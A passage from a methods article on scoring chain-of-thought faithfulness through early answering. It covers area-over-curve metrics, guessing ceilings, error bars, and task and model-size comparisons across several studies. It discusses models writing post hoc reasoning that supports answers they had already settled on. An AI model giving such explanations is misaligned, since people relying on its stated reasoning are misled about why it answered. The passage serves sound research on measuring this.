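| 2 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.80 |

Scores from tasks with different numbers of options are therefore not directly comparable. For example, a model might know the answers to half of a task's questions immediately and guess on the other half until its fourth and last step. Its AOC would be 0.35 with five options and 0.22 with two, although it depends on its reasoning equally often in both tasks. Dividing each score by its ceiling gives 0.5 in both cases. This correction is exact only for a model that either knows the answer or guesses, but it is better than comparing the raw scores.

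The number of options varied between the tasks that Lanham and colleagues used. Two of the four tasks that Radhakrishnan and colleagues used were sets of yes-or-no questions, and a model that guessed on those would score at most about 44 on their scale of 0 to 100 with four-step reasoning. The maximum also depends on the number of steps. On yes-or-no questions, it is 0.46 on a scale of 0 to 1 for a prompting method that produces six steps and 0.38 for one that produces two, even if the model uses the steps in the same way.

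A task's score can exceed the guessing ceiling. If a question contains a tempting wrong option, such as the 24% in the television problem, a model may choose it at every cut and switch only at the end, which would give a four-step sample an area of 0.875. A task score above the ceiling is therefore a sign that the early answers match the final answer less often than random guesses would. A preference for one letter lowers the score by producing more lucky matches, and the section on models of different size explains how to correct for it.

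### Pooled curves and scores for single answers

Radhakrishnan and colleagues compared ordinary chain of thought, cut into sentences, with reasoning made of subquestions and their answers. These formats have different kinds of steps, and a sample may have more steps in one format than in another. They therefore averaged over all samples, regardless of length or task, and drew one curve per prompting method against the percentage of the reasoning provided. Their score is the area over that curve in percentage points, so their 10.8 for ordinary chain of thought would be 0.108 on the scale used by Lanham and colleagues. Their paper also gives a separate overall "faithfulness score", which averages several tests after rescaling each to run from 0 to 1.

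Pooling makes it easy to compare methods, but it can distort the curve between 0% and 100%. Three-step samples have cuts at 33% and 67%, and five-step samples have cuts at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. If short samples come mostly from easy questions, a pooled curve can jump up at 33% and fall back at 40% because different samples supply the two points. Lanham and colleagues plotted each length separately to avoid such distortions. Another option is to draw straight lines between each sample's points and then average the lines. Pooling over tasks can also hide differences. Radhakrishnan and colleagues published separate curves for each task, which show that the methods were noticeably closer together on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, than on the other three tasks.

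In *On the Hardness of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ley, Tanneru and colleagues (2024) scored each piece of reasoning to find the samples a model depended on most, which they wanted to use as examples for prompting and training. An area built from matches is too coarse for this, since a four-step sample can have only eight values, from 0 to 0.875 in steps of 0.125. They replaced the match at each cut with the probability that the model gives to its final answer, and measured the area over that curve.

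On the television question, suppose the model gives option D a probability of 5% without reasoning, then 10%, 45%, 95% and 99% as the four sentences appear. The gaps from 1 are 0.95, 0.90, 0.55, 0.05 and 0.01, and the trapezoid rule gives an area of 0.495. If B is still ahead at the two-sentence cut, with 50%, scoring each cut only by whether the top answer matches the final one gives 0.625. The probability-based score is lower mainly because the second sentence raised the probability of D from 10% to 45% without changing the model's top choice.

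A drawback of using probabilities is that the curve no longer has to end at 100%. If a model gives its final answer a probability of 60% before any reasoning and after every step, the reasoning has changed nothing, but the area between this flat curve and the 100% line is 0.40. A score based on matches would be 0. An unsure model can therefore look as if it relies on its reasoning. To prevent this, one can measure the area up to the final probability instead of 100%, or at least publish the final probabilities. For the same reason, the 0.64 that Ley and colleagues found for GPT-3.5-Turbo on algebra problems isn't on the same scale as the scores of Lanham and colleagues.

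### Agreement or accuracy

Some researchers count correct answers at each cut instead of answers that match the final one. Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, forced answers at intervals of 20% of the reasoning, measured accuracy at each point, and called the result an AOC, following the 2023 paper. They interpret an AOC of 1 as meaning that the model can't answer correctly until it has the full reasoning, and a low AOC as meaning that most of the reasoning is post hoc.

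Comparing with the correct answer is misleading when a model settles early on a wrong one (see the previous section). The agreement area of such a sample is 0 or close to it, but its accuracy area is 1, the value that should indicate complete dependence on the reasoning. The accuracy area also falls whenever a model improves. If training raises accuracy by five percentage points at every cut, including the last, the accuracy area drops by 0.05 even if the model uses its reasoning exactly as before.

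The figures for Qwen3-14B before the paper's training show how hard such a score is to interpret. An accuracy curve ends at the model's final accuracy, so a model with the same accuracy at every cut would have a large area above its curve. The table compares that area with the AOC that Sivakumaran and colleagues report.

| Question set | Accuracy with full reasoning | Area if accuracy were the same at every cut | Reported AOC |
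|---|---|---|---|
| BBEH (hard reasoning puzzles) | 31.3% | 0.687 | 0.580 |
| ZebraLogicBench (logic-grid puzzles) | 32.6% | 0.674 | 0.520 |
| MuSR (murder mysteries) | 65.8% | 0.342 | 0.332 |
| FOLIO (formal logic) | 75.3% | 0.247 | 0.284 |

On the first two sets, the reported area is smaller than the flat curve would give. Taken literally, an AOC of 0.580 on BBEH means that accuracy averaged 42% along the curve, well above the 31.3% that the model reached with all its reasoning. The model may have done better when stopped early, or the researchers may have rescaled the curve or treated the last gap as zero. Sivakumaran and colleagues don't state their integration rule or mention any rescaling, so we can't tell which explanation is right from the reported numbers.

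A pilot experiment by Han, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Models Have Thought Enough*, suggests that stopping a model early sometimes improves its answer. They were studying overthinking, in which reasoning models keep writing after they have what they need. They ran a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's reasoning on the MATH-500 problems, and kept the first 75%, 50% or 25% of its thinking. At the cut they inserted a sentence saying that the model had enough information to answer. They then computed the accuracy retention ratio (ARR), which is the share of originally correct answers that stay correct after the cut, and the error correction rate (ECR), which is the share of originally wrong answers that become correct.

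With 75% of the thinking, the model kept over 90% of its correct answers. With 50%, it kept roughly 75%, and with 25%, nearly 50%. Han and colleagues concluded that later steps contribute little to correctness. That seems too strong, since the model lost about a quarter of its correct answers without the second half of the thinking. Han and colleagues also found that cutting more of the thinking corrected more of the errors, so the ECR rose.

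If the model's accuracy with full reasoning is $A$, its accuracy at a cut is

$$A \times \text{ARR} + (1 - A) \times \text{ECR}.$$

The second term raises accuracy through answers that changed. An accuracy curve therefore counts a change from wrong to right as if the missing reasoning had made no difference, and the change can cancel out another from right to wrong. Suppose that a model answers 100 questions with its full reasoning and gets 60 right. When the experimenter removes half of the reasoning, the 100 answers divide as follows:

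| Answer with full reasoning | Answer after the cut | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 50 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 |
| Wrong | Right | 10 |
| Wrong | The same wrong answer | 20 |
| Wrong | A different wrong answer | 10 |

The second half of the reasoning changed 30 of the 100 answers and left 70 the same. An accuracy curve would be flat here and would not show this effect, because accuracy after the cut is still 60%. Something similar probably happened when Lanham and colleagues tested logic questions from LogiQA. Reasoning raised accuracy by only one percentage point, yet the AOC was the second highest of their eight tasks.

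The size of the second term depends on how often the model is wrong. Han and colleagues report 92.0% accuracy on MATH-500, so their ECR is computed from only about 40 wrong answers. Even if a cut had corrected half of them, accuracy would have risen by just four points. On BBEH, where Qwen3-14B got more than two-thirds of the questions wrong, corrected errors could affect the curve much more. An experimenter who reports accuracy should therefore also report the ARR and ECR separately, along with the same-answer rate.

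The choice between these scores depends on what the experimenter wants to find out:

| Score | Example | Most suitable for |
|---|---|---|
| Matches, weighted by length | Lanham and colleagues | Estimating how often reasoning is post hoc on a task |
| Matches, pooled by percentage | Radhakrishnan and colleagues | Comparing formats whose steps differ, on the same questions |
| Probability of the final answer | Ley and colleagues | Ranking individual samples of reasoning |
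| Accuracy | Sivakumaran and colleagues | Finding how much reasoning a model needs to be right |

### Error bars and noise from resampling

An AOC is estimated from a limited set of questions, so another set would give a slightly different score. Radhakrishnan and colleagues used 300 questions per task and drew standard errors on their curves. Lanham and colleagues give no range for their task scores. Neither do Sivakumaran and colleagues, who report theirs to three decimal places although their BBEH set had only 120 questions. With that many questions and an accuracy of 31%, the standard error for a single point on the curve is about four percentage points, so the third decimal place has no meaning.

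Ley and colleagues give a range for every AOC score, mostly 0.02 or 0.03 on either side, but don't say what kind of range it is. Their range for an accuracy of 60% is 0.05 on either side, which matches the standard error for about 100 questions. If the AOC ranges are also standard errors, a 95% interval would be about twice as wide, at 0.04 to 0.06 on either side. Many of the differences between their methods are smaller than that. They also list 240 p-values, each the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the method had no effect. Even if no method had any effect, about 12 of these would fall below the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance.

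Samples from the same question tend to behave alike. A common mistake is to treat them as independent, which makes the standard error of the AOC too small. With 300 questions and 100 samples for each, there are 30,000 areas to average. If the area depended almost entirely on the question, these would give only about as much information as 300 independent samples, and the true standard error would be ten times larger than the ordinary formula gives. The usual solution is to draw questions at random with replacement, keeping all the samples of each question together, and recompute the AOC, repeating this about a thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval. To compare two prompting methods on the same questions, one should recompute the difference between them in each draw, which removes the variation they share.

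Sampling the forced answers adds noise that a larger set of questions won't remove. Suppose a model gives one of five options a probability of 80% and each of the others 5%, and its reasoning never changes these probabilities. If the experimenter samples an answer at each cut, two answers match with probability 0.80² + 4 × 0.05², or 65%. The expected gap is then 0.35 at every cut before the last, and with four steps the AOC is 0.31. Taking the most probable option at each cut gives the correct score of 0. If sampling is unavoidable, the experimenter can estimate how much of the gap is noise by forcing the answer twice after the full reasoning and measuring how often the two answers differ.

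The reasoning itself also varies between runs. In an appendix, Lanham and colleagues give the probability that two independent samples of reasoning on the same question reach the same answer. They use this as a baseline for their paraphrasing test, but it would also be useful for early answering. Suppose two independent samples agree 70% of the time and the no-reasoning answer matches the final answer 68% of the time. The no-reasoning answer then predicts a sample's final answer almost as well as a second full sample does. The 32-point gap between the match rate and 100% still suggests that the answer depends on which argument the model happens to write, but it is poor evidence that reasoning consistently leads the model away from its first answer.

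Resampling is a bigger problem for the adding-mistakes test, which Lanham and colleagues also scored with an AOC. The model writes a new continuation after the planted error, so its answer can change even if the error had no effect. The adding-mistakes score was higher than the early-answering score on all eight tasks, and some of that difference may come from resampling. To measure this, the experimenter can let the model continue from the same point without the error and count how often the answer changes.

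## Comparing tasks: why AQuA and LogiQA differ from easy science questions

In the 2023 experiment, the same model had an AOC of 0.44 on algebra word problems and 0.02 on easy science questions. Most of this difference arises because the model usually answers the easy questions correctly without any reasoning, so cutting the reasoning short can change very little. Later experiments on reasoning models mostly show the same pattern, but they also include hard questions on which the answer hardly ever changes.

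### The eight tasks

Lanham and colleagues chose eight sets of multiple-choice questions on which they expected written reasoning to help. The table gives the AOC for each set and the 175-billion-parameter model's accuracy with and without written reasoning.

| Task | What the questions ask | AOC | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | Algebra word problems of varying difficulty | 0.44 | 28% | 43% | 15.32 |
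| LogiQA | Logic questions from China's civil service exam, in translation | 0.26 | 42% | 43% | 1.02 |
| MMLU | Exam questions on 57 subjects, from the sciences to the humanities | 0.12 | 68% | 71% | 3.77 |
| HellaSwag | Choosing how a short text continues, which is trivial for people | 0.12 | 71% | 66% | −4.69 |
| TruthfulQA | Factual questions that invite a common misconception | 0.11 | 59% | 63% | 4.38 |
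| OpenBookQA | Elementary-school science | 0.07 | 82% | 84% | 2.71 |
| ARC Challenge | Grade-school science that simple word matching can't solve | 0.05 | 88% | 90% | 2.28 |
| ARC Easy | Other grade-school science questions | 0.02 | 96% | 96% | 0.77 |

On AQuA, where the reasoning changed more than 60% of the answers, the same-answer rate stayed low until the last two sentences of the reasoning. The reasoning changed fewer than 10% of the answers on the three sets of science questions at the bottom of the table. The tasks rank in almost the same order on the adding-mistakes test.

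The number of answer options explains very little of the spread in scores. The guessing ceiling for four-step reasoning is 0.70 for AQuA, which has five options, and 0.66 for LogiQA and ARC Easy, which have four. Dividing each score by its ceiling gives 0.63 for AQuA, 0.40 for LogiQA and 0.03 for ARC Easy.

### Does the score follow the gain in accuracy?

Lanham and colleagues reported little correlation between how much a task's answers depend on the written reasoning (AOC) and how much the reasoning improves accuracy (gain). They pointed to LogiQA, which has the second-highest AOC and almost no gain. Across all eight tasks in the table, the Pearson correlation between AOC and gain is about 0.72, which is fairly strong (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 would be none). Without AQuA, it is about −0.10. AQuA produces nearly all of the correlation because it is so far from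 the other tasks on both measures.

So "little correlation" describes the other seven tasks well, but not the full set. Seven points are also too few to rule out a strong relationship in either direction, because the usual 95% interval around their correlation of −0.10 runs from about −0.8 to 0.7.

Accuracy without reasoning predicts the AOC much better. The correlation between the two is −0.94 across the eight tasks and −0.95 without AQuA, so the AOC tends to be lower on tasks where the model is more accurate without reasoning. Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, ran the same eight tasks on three families of open models, comparing only the answers with and without reasoning. The pattern also holds for one of these models, Meta's Llama 2 70B, where their figures give a correlation of 0.97 between accuracy without reasoning and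 the same-answer rate.

### Why LogiQA answers change without improving

Corrected and spoiled answers offset each other in the accuracy gain, but both raise the AOC. On LogiQA, they nearly cancel out.

Lanham and colleagues didn't publish a breakdown of these changes, but the Llama 2 70B results show how large they can be. On 651 LogiQA questions, reasoning changed 42% of the model's answers and slightly lowered its accuracy, from 43.9% to 41.6%.

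These three figures limit the possible breakdowns but don't determine a single one. The next table shows the two extremes and one case in between, per 100 questions.

| Without reasoning → with reasoning | Fewest corrections | A case in between | Most corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right → right | 42 | 30 | 22 |
| Right → wrong | 2 | 14 | 22 |
| Wrong → right | 0 | 12 | 20 |
| Wrong → the same wrong answer | 16 | 28 | 36 |
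| Wrong → a different wrong answer | 40 | 16 | 0 |

In every column, 42 answers change and accuracy falls by two points. The real figures are probably nearer the middle, since it would be odd if reasoning never corrected a mistake or never led from one wrong answer to another. Even in the most favourable column, the reasoning changes more answers from right to wrong than it corrects.

Lanham and colleagues concluded from LogiQA that reasoning may be faithful even when it doesn't improve accuracy. That is reasonable in that the answer does depend on the text. But when a model gives two options similar probability, it can write a plausible argument for either. Comparing independent samples of reasoning, as in the baseline for the paraphrasing test, would show how much of LogiQA's AOC comes from such cases.

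### How easy questions limit the score

On easy tasks, the score has a limit that doesn't depend on how the model uses its reasoning. Let $A_0$ be the accuracy without reasoning and $A_1$ the accuracy with it. A question has only one correct option, so if the model is right both times, its two answers must match. The share of questions that it gets right both times is smallest when its mistakes with and without reasoning never fall on the same question. The same-answer rate without reasoning, $S(0)$, therefore satisfies

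$$S(0) \ge A_0 + A_1 - 1.$$

On ARC Easy, accuracy is 96% both with and without reasoning, so the two sets of answers must match on at least 0.96 + 0.96 − 1 = 92% of questions and can differ on at most 8%. If accuracy at the later cuts is no lower than accuracy without reasoning, the 8% limit holds at every cut, and the trapezoid rule gives an AOC of at most 0.07 for four-step reasoning. The actual score of 0.02 should be compared with 0.07, not with AQuA's 0.44.

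The limit is much looser on the other two science sets. By the same calculation, the AOC could have been as high as 0.19 on ARC Challenge and 0.30 on OpenBookQA, but the actual scores were 0.05 and 0.07. They were low mainly because the model tended to repeat its mistakes. On OpenBookQA it was right 82% of the time without reasoning, yet its answers with and without reasoning matched more than 90% of the time. It therefore gave the same wrong answer both times on at least 8% of the questions, which is nearly half of its original mistakes. The post hoc reasoning on those questions matters because the model wrote several sentences in support of a mistake it would have made anyway.

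The results for Llama 2 70B show the measured rate next to the limit for all eight tasks.

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Lowest possible same-answer rate | Measured same-answer rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | 26% | 35% | 0% | 39% |
| LogiQA | 44% | 42% | 0% | 58% |
| TruthfulQA | 42% | 46% | 0% | 57% |
| MMLU | 55% | 64% | 19% | 57% |
| HellaSwag | 72% | 63% | 35% | 69% |
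| OpenBookQA | 75% | 74% | 49% | 74% |
| ARC Challenge | 77% | 77% | 53% | 76% |
| ARC Easy | 92% | 92% | 84% | 92% |

The measured rate is well above the limit on every task except ARC Easy. Easy questions leave less room for a high score, but most of the agreement on the other tasks comes from the model giving the same answer both times, whether right or wrong.

Bentham and colleagues note that the correct option in TruthfulQA's validation set is always A. A very small model, Pythia with 70 million parameters, scored 100% on it without reasoning because it nearly always picks A. After they shuffled the options, it scored 26%. An experimenter should shuffle the options before comparing TruthfulQA with other tasks, since a preference for one letter raises both the accuracy and the same-answer rate.

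### Difficulty or logical form

Lanham and colleagues offered two explanations for the high scores on AQuA and LogiQA. The model may rely more on reasoning in these tasks because it does poorly without it. Alternatively, because both tasks involve logical reasoning, it may be clearer that the answer should follow from the steps. We can't tell these explanations apart from the eight tasks, because the two logical tasks are also the two hardest for the model.

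An experiment with addition problems can separate the effect of difficulty from that of logical form. Lanham and colleagues gave models of several sizes sums of 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers, each with two or three digits, so only the difficulty changed. For a model of a given size, the answers with and without reasoning matched more often on the easier sums. Difficulty therefore affects the result even when logical form stays constant. Lanham and colleagues also found that the most suitable model size differs between tasks. This further supports the explanation based on difficulty, and they took it as a reason to doubt the one based on logical form.

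*Towards Better Chain-of-Thought* (2024) provides some evidence against the logical-form explanation. It reports a manual check of 50 pairs of reasoning and answer from six datasets, using Llama 3.1 8B. A pair counted as unfaithful if wrong reasoning came with a right answer, or right reasoning with a wrong one. Logical reasoning tasks had more of these mismatches than the others, but one would expect fewer if logical form made answers follow from the steps. This is weaker evidence than the addition experiment, because the check doesn't measure whether the answer depends on the reasoning. An answer can depend heavily on a faulty argument and still be right by luck, which is fairly likely when there are only a few options.

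A task is difficult in this sense if a particular model can't do it without reasoning, and such tasks don't always look complicated to a person. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) compared simple and complex questions in SimpleQA-Verified, a set of short factual questions labelled by whether they need reasoning or several steps. The researchers found that reasoning didn't help much more on the complex questions than on the simple ones. They concluded that it mainly helped the model recall facts stored in its network, rather than break questions into parts. A plain factual question can therefore have a high AOC if the model needs to write something before it can retrieve the fact.

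### Easy and hard questions for reasoning models

Boppana and colleagues found a similar split in reasoning models between MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. At each point in the thinking, they compared the forced answer with the judgement of a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the text so far and either predicted the final answer or declined if the text didn't yet point to one. If the forced answer matches the final answer long before the second model can identify it, the reasoning model has settled on an answer without writing it down.

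They summarised this by comparing how fast the two predictions improve as the thinking goes on. A difference near 0 means they improve at about the same rate, so the text is keeping up with the model's own answer.

| Model | MMLU-Redux | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.505 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.334 | 0.185 |

DeepSeek-R1's forced answers on MMLU-Redux accurately predicted its final answer from the start, while those on GPQA-Diamond began near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues suggested that MMLU questions mostly require recall, whereas GPQA questions require several steps of reasoning. The contrast is much weaker for GPT-OSS 120B, so the task alone doesn't determine the result. Boppana and colleagues described the result as an interaction between the model and how difficult the task is for that model.

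How much the reasoning matters also varies a good deal between questions in the same task. On an MMLU question about what the term "New World Order" meant, a classifier reading DeepSeek-R1's activations was over 90% confident of the final answer before the thinking began. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through the four options three times. On another MMLU question, about printing part of a tuple in Python 3, the model at first favoured an answer that is right only for Python 2. At the 38th step it identified the difference between the versions and changed its answer. The classifier was at least 90% confident throughout in 215 of 522 MMLU responses, or 41%. A task can therefore have a low score even though the reasoning mattered on many of its questions.

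### How often the answer never changes

Datta and colleagues provide the widest recent comparison of tasks. They tested four Qwen3 models and gpt-oss-20b on four kinds of task. The models answered multiple-choice questions with four options, solved maths problems whose correct numeric answer is a single token, wrote queries for a search tool, and picked one tool from a list.

Their main measure is the position of the last change of answer. Let $A_i$ be the forced answer after $i$ sentences. The last switch is

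$$t^* = \max\{\, i : A_i \ne A_{i+1} \,\},$$

and $t^* = -1$ if the answer never changes. For the television row B, B, B, D, D, the last switch is $t^* = 2$, because the answer changes between the second and third sentences. A value of −1 is a stricter condition than a match between the no-reasoning answer and the final one. A sample with answers C, B, C would match at the start and the end, but its answer did change along the way.

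They also computed the measure after smoothing out brief flips, so more samples count as never having changed. The table gives the share of samples whose answer never changed, before and after smoothing. The gpt-oss-20b figures are for its high reasoning setting.

| Task | Qwen3-4B, raw | Qwen3-4B, smoothed | gpt-oss-20b, raw | gpt-oss-20b, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 58.6% | 67.0% | 56.1% | 63.6% |
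| Numeric answer | 19.4% | 23.5% | 9.9% | 14.6% |
| Search query | 53.5% | 63.0% | 74.7% | 97.3% |
| Tool selection | 97.7% | 98.8% | 87.3% | 96.1% |

Qwen3-4B nearly always picked the same tool wherever its reasoning was cut, even with no thinking. On numeric questions, its answer changed at least once in about four-fifths of the samples. This fits the difference between AQuA and the science questions, since a model can often match a request to a tool directly but usually has to work through a calculation.

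Part of the gap between numeric and multiple-choice questions comes from the format. A model that consistently favors one of four letters can give that letter from start to finish and will sometimes be right, but it is unlikely to guess the right number before doing any calculation. The single-token restriction also affects the comparison between models, because Qwen3 and gpt-oss split numbers into tokens differently and so may not have the same numeric questions.

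On the search task, smoothing raises the share of gpt-oss-20b samples with no change from 74.7% to 97.3%. Datta and colleagues sampled each forced query at random, so sampling noise probably accounts for much of what smoothing removes here.

The headline result is that Qwen3-4B changed its answer on only 32% of queries, but that figure depends heavily on the mix of tasks. Pooling the smoothed figures in proportion to the number of samples (1,000 for each task, except 500 for numeric questions) gives 31%, close to the headline. Using the raw figures gives 37%, and counting each task equally gives 43%. None of these rates is a good guide to how often the model would change its answer on a new task.

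They also measured how much of the thinking came after the last change of answer. For Qwen3-4B, it was 36% of the tokens on multiple-choice questions and 43% on numeric ones. These percentages evidently leave out samples whose answer never changed. Counting all of the thinking in those samples as coming after the answer was fixed would raise the averages to roughly 73% for multiple-choice questions and 54% for numeric ones.

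### Hard questions whose answers stay the same

Datta and colleagues ran the same procedure on three harder sets: GPQA-Diamond, the AIME 2026 mathematics competition, and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions from many fields.

| Question set | Accuracy | Answer never changed, raw | Answer never changed, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5.2% | 39.2% | 48.9% |
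| GPQA-Diamond | 56.1% | 35.5% | 43.8% |
| AIME 2026 | 72.7% | 27.2% | 27.2% |

Humanity's Last Exam has the most unchanged answers even though the model got almost everything wrong, so difficulty alone doesn't make answers depend on reasoning. The limit from the previous subsections can't explain this result, since it only forces answers to match when accuracy is high. More likely, the model can't make progress on many of these questions by writing, so it keeps its first guess and builds an argument around it. The answer depends most on the reasoning when the model can't answer directly but can get further by writing out the steps.

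The AIME row is weak evidence. Its percentages almost exactly match 8 and 3 out of 11 questions, so the sample was probably tiny once the researchers removed questions with answers longer than one token.

Liu and Wang (2025), in *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning*, found the same pattern on five question sets. Their main model was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on R1's reasoning. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence and recorded each sample's answer convergence ratio (ACR), the share of sentences needed before the answer stops changing. If the answer stops changing at the seventh of ten sentences, the ACR is 0.7. For a sample with $n$ sentences, the ACR is $(t^* + 1)/n$ in the notation used above.

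The ACR is always at least as large as the sample's area over the curve. If every answer before the settling point differs from the final one, the trapezoid rule gives an area of ACR − 1/(2$n$). If some earlier answers match the final one, the area is smaller, but the ACR doesn't change. A single late flip can push the ACR close to 1 even if almost all the sample's other answers were the same. Liu and Wang didn't smooth their answers in this analysis, so their ratios probably overstate how late the model settles.

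The next table shows where the ACR distribution peaks for each question set and what happened when Liu and Wang stopped the thinking as soon as ten cuts in a row had given the same answer.

| Question set | Most common ACR | Accuracy with full thinking | Accuracy with early stop | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NaturalQuestions (factual questions) | Near 0 | 35.0% | 38.4% | 37% |
| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | About 0.8 | 89.4% | 87.6% | 18% |
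| MATH-500 (competition-style maths) | About 0.8 | 91.0% | 55.0% | 75% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Near 0.9 | 33.3% | 14.1% | 77% |
| AIME 2024 | Near 0.9 | 73.3% | 13.3% | 82% |

This model did about equally well on NaturalQuestions (35.0% correct) and GPQA-Diamond (33.3%), but it usually settled on its answer almost immediately on NaturalQuestions and only near the end on GPQA-Diamond. GSM8K is easy for the model, but its answers still usually settled late because even a simple word problem needs a few calculations. Accuracy after reasoning is therefore a poor guide to how much the reasoning matters. The 2023 results tracked accuracy without reasoning, which Liu and Wang didn't report.

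On NaturalQuestions, further thinking sometimes made the answer worse. When asked who voices Nala in *The Lion King*, the model wrote the correct answer, Moira Kelly, in its reasoning, then wrote that it "doesn't sound right" and eventually answered Julie Kavner. This seems to conflict with *Thinking to Recall*, which found that reasoning helps models recall facts. But the two studies used different questions, and reasoning may help recall only when the model has learned a fact but can't retrieve it immediately.

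Liu and Wang state in their abstract that models working on maths typically settle on an answer after 60% of the reasoning steps, but the distribution peaks at about 80% on both GSM8K and MATH-500. Both can be true if many samples settle much earlier than the most common point, which would pull the average down. The redundant share of the reasoning would be 40% by the first figure and 20% by the second.

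A run of identical answers does not always mean that the model's answer is fixed. On MATH-500, stopping the model after it gave the same answer at ten cuts in a row lowered its accuracy from 91% to 55%, because in many cases it would have gone on to change that answer. A reasoning model often spends its first sentences restating the problem and planning, and its forced answer during that time may be a guess that it repeats until the real calculation begins. The same rule did no harm on factual questions, where the model often has nothing more than its first guess.

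## Comparing models of different size and ability

The comparisons in the previous section mostly varied the questions, but Lanham and colleagues also compared different models on the same questions. They did this because someone who needs a reliable explanation, for example in medicine, could choose a less accurate model if its answers do depend on its reasoning. They expected larger models' answers to depend less on the written reasoning, because a model that can already predict the answer has less use for it. Their results mostly agreed, but later experiments suggest that size matters mainly because it affects what a model can do without writing anything.

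### The no-reasoning shortcut

To save computation, Lanham and colleagues compared their models only by $S(0)$, the same-answer rate with all the reasoning removed. Without the reasoning, the prompt for a question is the same for every sample, so the model needs to answer each question without reasoning only once, however many samples of reasoning the experimenter collects.

They thought this was enough because $S(0)$ closely predicted the results of the full early-answering and adding-mistakes tests, and in particular ranked the eight tasks in the same order as the AOC. But that check compared different tasks answered by the 175-billion-parameter model, and they then used the shortcut to rank different models on the same task. A measure that ranks tasks well can still rank models badly, and they didn't run the full test on the smaller models to check whether this one does.

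The shortcut also loses the shape of the curve. Suppose the same-answer rate never falls as the model sees more steps, and let $g_0 = 1 - S(0)$. The trapezoid rule then gives

$$\frac{g_0}{2n} \;\le\; \text{AOC}_n \;\le\; g_0\left(1 - \frac{1}{2n}\right).$$

If $S(0)$ is 40% and the reasoning has four steps, the AOC can be anywhere from 0.075 to 0.525. It is lowest if the model's answer settles after the first step and highest if it settles only at the last. With 200 steps, the range is 0.0015 to 0.5985, so for a reasoning model a low $S(0)$ gives almost no information about when the answer became fixed.

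A high $S(0)$ is more informative. When $S(0)$ is 96%, the AOC for four steps can't exceed 0.035 under the same assumption. The shortcut can therefore show that a model hardly needs its reasoning on a task, but it is poor at ranking models that do need it.

### The 2023 results for size

Lanham and colleagues tested assistants with between 810 million and 175 billion parameters, all trained with RLHF. On seven of the eight tasks, the 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. On most tasks, models changed their answers steadily less often as size increased from 13 billion to 175 billion parameters. The researchers called this inverse scaling, meaning that a property gets worse as models grow.

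On six tasks (all except AQuA and LogiQA), the 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer most often, and the same-answer rate forms a V when plotted against model size. Lanham and colleagues suspected that models smaller than this couldn't yet use reasoning, since they gained little or no accuracy from it. On four tasks, the model that gained the most accuracy from reasoning also changed its answer most often.

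In the addition experiment, agreement was higher on easier sums, and it rose with model size for each kind of sum. A typical sample shows why the written reasoning might matter on longer sums. To add eight two-digit numbers, the 175-billion-parameter model added them in pairs, wrote down the four subtotals, and then added those.

Lanham and colleagues concluded that, on a given task, "only models of a certain capability level (but no higher)" seem to produce faithful reasoning. They suggested that someone who wants reasoning that explains a model's behaviour may have to use a less capable model than the best available, especially for easy tasks.

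### The replication and the preference for certain letters

These models all came from one company's private series. Bentham and colleagues repeated the comparison on three open families: Llama 2 (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters), Pythia (70 million to 2.8 billion), and Google's FLAN-T5 together with the related FLAN-UL2 (77 million to 20 billion).

They found a similar trend in some conditions, but with turning points at different model sizes. In the Pythia models, the same-answer rate fell until about 1 billion parameters, rather than 13 billion, and then rose. In Llama 2, it already seemed to be rising at 7 billion, so any turning point must be below that. The Llama 2 trend looks less uniform in their published figures, where the rate rose on five tasks between 7 and 70 billion parameters but fell on AQuA, MMLU and, very slightly, TruthfulQA. On AQuA, the 70-billion-parameter model was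 the only one of the three Llama 2 models to gain much from reasoning.

FLAN-T5 alone showed no clear trend, though some of its figures look wrong. On ARC Challenge, the 11.3-billion-parameter and 77-million-parameter models have the same published accuracies and same-answer rate to two decimal places. By those figures, the larger model did no better than guessing, yet it got 90.5% on HellaSwag without reasoning. A mistake in loading the model or copying the results would explain this.

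The Pythia V has a simpler explanation than a change in how models use reasoning. The 70-million-parameter model had a same-answer rate of 99.6% on ARC Challenge with an accuracy of 24%, so it was probably picking the same letter almost every time, as it did on TruthfulQA. To correct for this, Bentham and colleagues asked each question again with the options in a random new order, still without reasoning. Let $\ell_j$ be the letter that the model picks on question $j$ in the usual order and $\tilde{\ell}_j$ the letter it picks after the shuffle. For $N$ questions, the corrected score is

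$$S_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{S(0)}{L}, \qquad L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_j \mathbb{1}\left[\ell_j = \tilde{\ell}_j\right].$$

$L$ is the share of questions on which the model keeps the same letter after the options are reordered. Bentham and colleagues plotted results based on $L$ but didn't list its values, so the values of $L$ below are illustrative. If Pythia-70M always keeps its letter, $L$ is 1 and its corrected score is 0.996 / 1, or about 1.0. A model that guesses but changes its letter more often, with an $S(0)$ of 0.35 and an $L$ of 0.35, also gets 1.0. Llama 2 70B, whose $S(0)$ on this task was 0.764, might keep its letter on only 30% of questions because it picks the same content in its new position. Its corrected score would be 0.764 / 0.30, or about 2.5.

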